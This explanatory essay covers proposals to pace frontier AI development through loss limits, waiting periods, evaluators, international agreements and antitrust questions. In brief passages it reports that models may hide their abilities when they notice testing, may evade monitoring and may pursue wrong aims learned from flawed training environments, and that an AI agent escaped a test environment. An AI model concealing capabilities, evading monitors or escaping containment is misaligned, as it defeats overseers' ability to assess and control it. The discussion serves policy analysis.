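Pachocki argues that most of a model's abilities come from its skill at prediction (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). He expects "further transformative capabilities" once loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, a perplexity of about 2 (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). He proposes that developers stop at an agreed limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone.

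Perplexity usually falls when a better training method makes a model more capable, even if training compute stays the same. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a member of the testing group METR who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

Comparing companies is harder because, as Davidmanheim points out, Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same 100 words equally well, with a total loss of 105. If the first divides the words into 130 tokens and the second into 150, their losses per token are 0.81 and 0.70, and only the second appears to have reached Pachocki's range. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this, provided that both companies used the same text and neither had trained on it.

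Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, raises more serious objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes OpenAI's figures and publishes Anthropic's own, but warns that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. The Chinese site 凤凰网科技 reports his examples in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

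Kaplan also argues that developers could cheat with almost no downside by changing their training in ways that worsen the loss figure without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining would also encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong aims. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also warns that companies could use the time to find better training methods.

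These are strong objections to a limit based only on loss, but Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. A model could hide its abilities if it notices it is being tested, and Pachocki expects models to get better at noticing. Compared with these added measures, loss is probably harder for a model to falsify but easier for its developer, so regulators would want both kinds of measure.

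### How much time a delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much these measures would slow progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives median estimates and describes those for the waiting periods as highly uncertain.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
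| 14-day wait before each new model can do AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| Same | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| Same | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

The first figure is so small mainly because Anthropic's research continues while the pretraining run is delayed. Staff can test ideas on smaller models, so a run that starts in January can use better methods than one that started in November. If the compute needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, six weeks of progress would shorten a 100-day run by about 11 days. Developers can also improve existing models through reinforcement learning during the delay, and a dangerous ability may depend more on that work than on the delayed run. Lifland thinks the estimate is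 slightly too low, but only a much larger error would change the conclusion.

A waiting period slows the research itself because each model starts helping to develop its successor later. The successor then has its own wait, so the delays add up. The larger estimates assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small, which Lifland calls generous.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" for a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind. Both he and Lifland could be right, because Anthropic could lose much of its lead while the world gains only a few days. The delay may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to protect the model from theft, a benefit the 2–3 day estimate does not measure.

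### Why companies find it hard to slow down alone

Suppose two firms compete for a market worth 100, and each can either race or limit its pace. If they make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one races, it takes 80. An accident would hurt both firms, whoever caused it. Each firm's expected loss from an accident is 10 if neither races, 20 if one does and 30 if both do.

| | Firm B paces | Firm B races |
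|---|---|---|
| **Firm A paces** | A gets 40, B gets 40 | A gets 0, B gets 60 |
| **Firm A races** | A gets 60, B gets 0 | A gets 20, B gets 20 |

Firm A gets 20 more by racing whatever firm B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 20 each, although each would get 40 if both paced. A promise to slow down doesn't change this, because each firm gains by breaking it.

A penalty can make pacing a better choice than racing. If inspectors catch a racing firm with probability *v* and fine it *F*, pacing is better when *vF* is more than 20, so a commitment with no penalty fails however good the inspectors are. A fine of 25 is enough if inspectors catch 90 per cent of violations, but if they catch only 10 per cent, the fine must exceed 200.

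Firms that fear an accident more may not need a penalty. If the expected loss to each is 50 when one firm races and 60 when both do, a firm that expects its rival to pace gets 40 by pacing and only 30 by racing. If it expects its rival to race, it still does better by racing, because it loses 10 instead of 30. Such firms mainly need to be able to trust each other. Altman and Brockman's statement that they would rather not build superintelligence than lose control of it suggests that they see the stakes this way. OpenAI also says that an AI agent's escape from a test environment led it to suspend work on its strongest models in September, both training and testing, and that this put it at a real disadvantage against competitors.

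When more firms compete to develop AI, one that fears accidents less than the others can restart the race. The biologists who agreed to the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments also had rivals, but unlike AI firms, they had no investors expecting a return.

### Checking what companies do

Outsiders can estimate a company's computing power from its chips and electricity use, but they can't tell whether its staff asked a new model for research advice during a 14-day wait. To check that, evaluators would need access to internal records. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to give several independent organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. These organisations would check safety practices, report incidents and monitor how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI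 agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, but they will do little to reassure competitors unless they can publish unfavorable findings. The nuclear industry's inspectors keep their grades secret, but a regulator that can close plants backs them.

### Agreement among governments

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on November 30 that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham wants countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law.

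The G20 includes both the United States and China, so it is a sensible place to start. But its declarations do not bind its members, and the compact as Burnham described it does not limit the speed of AI development. The compact would probably contribute most to pacing by setting shared rules for independent checks, which any later limit would need. The White House has also taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, which Amodei welcomes.

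Lifland considers international agreement essential. The AI Futures Project thinks making superintelligence safe could take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. It proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate. If China refused an agreement, American companies would resume research, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

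### The antitrust problem

On September 18 a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to unreasonable restraints of trade, and good intentions may not be a legal defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that the ban protected public safety.

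Companies that slow down separately face less antitrust risk, because courts require evidence of an agreement and not just similar behaviour. The law also generally protects companies that jointly ask Congress for new rules. A private agreement to hold back models until every company had reached a milestone would be much riskier.

Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could give companies cover to discuss prices or divide up customers. Guidance could identify which exchanges regulators would allow, such as warnings about a newly discovered flaw, but it would not stop private plaintiffs like the subscribers from suing.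 If Congress set the limits itself, companies would not need to agree on them.

### The case against pacing

Opponents of pacing point first to the benefits that people would have to wait for. Jones's model of growth and extinction offers a rough way to weigh those benefits against the risk. If advanced AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year, a two-month delay leaves people about 1.7 per cent poorer from then on than they would otherwise have been. Assuming a year of life is worth about six years' consumption, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1.7 ÷ 6, or about 0.3 percentage points. Supporters of pacing may think that easy to achieve, but on this calculation someone who puts the entire risk at 0.1 per cent must reject the delay. The calculation leaves out medicine, and patients who need a treatment soon would lose the most from waiting.

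Opponents also fear that American restraint would help China, whose best open-weight models are only some months behind. Amodei says that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If the AI Futures Project is right that a 60–90-day wait would delay the automation of white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, the wait alone could use up much of that lead. Amodei replies that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that the United States can slow China in other ways. He supports the three chip-control bills that the House attached to its defence bill. His plan therefore depends on export controls, which have worked only partly.

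A third charge is that large companies want rules to protect themselves from competition. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, saanyaojha calls this a familiar response to Amodei's warnings but rejects it, believing that he feels a genuine obligation to describe what he expects. Whatever Amodei's motives, the rules would affect competition in different ways. A limit on the most capable models would restrain the leaders first and give smaller companies time to catch up, but it would also stop newcomers from overtaking the leaders. Mandatory testing and resident evaluators would cost small companies proportionally more, much as approval costs drove small breeders out of genetically modified crops. Congress could reduce this problem by applying the rules only to models near the frontier.

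Americans seem to favour slowing AI development. In an AP-NORC poll published on October 8, 2026, 64 per cent of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 per cent said it was developing too slowly. But people who think AI is developing too fast would not necessarily accept waiting longer for a medicine or letting a foreign rival catch up.
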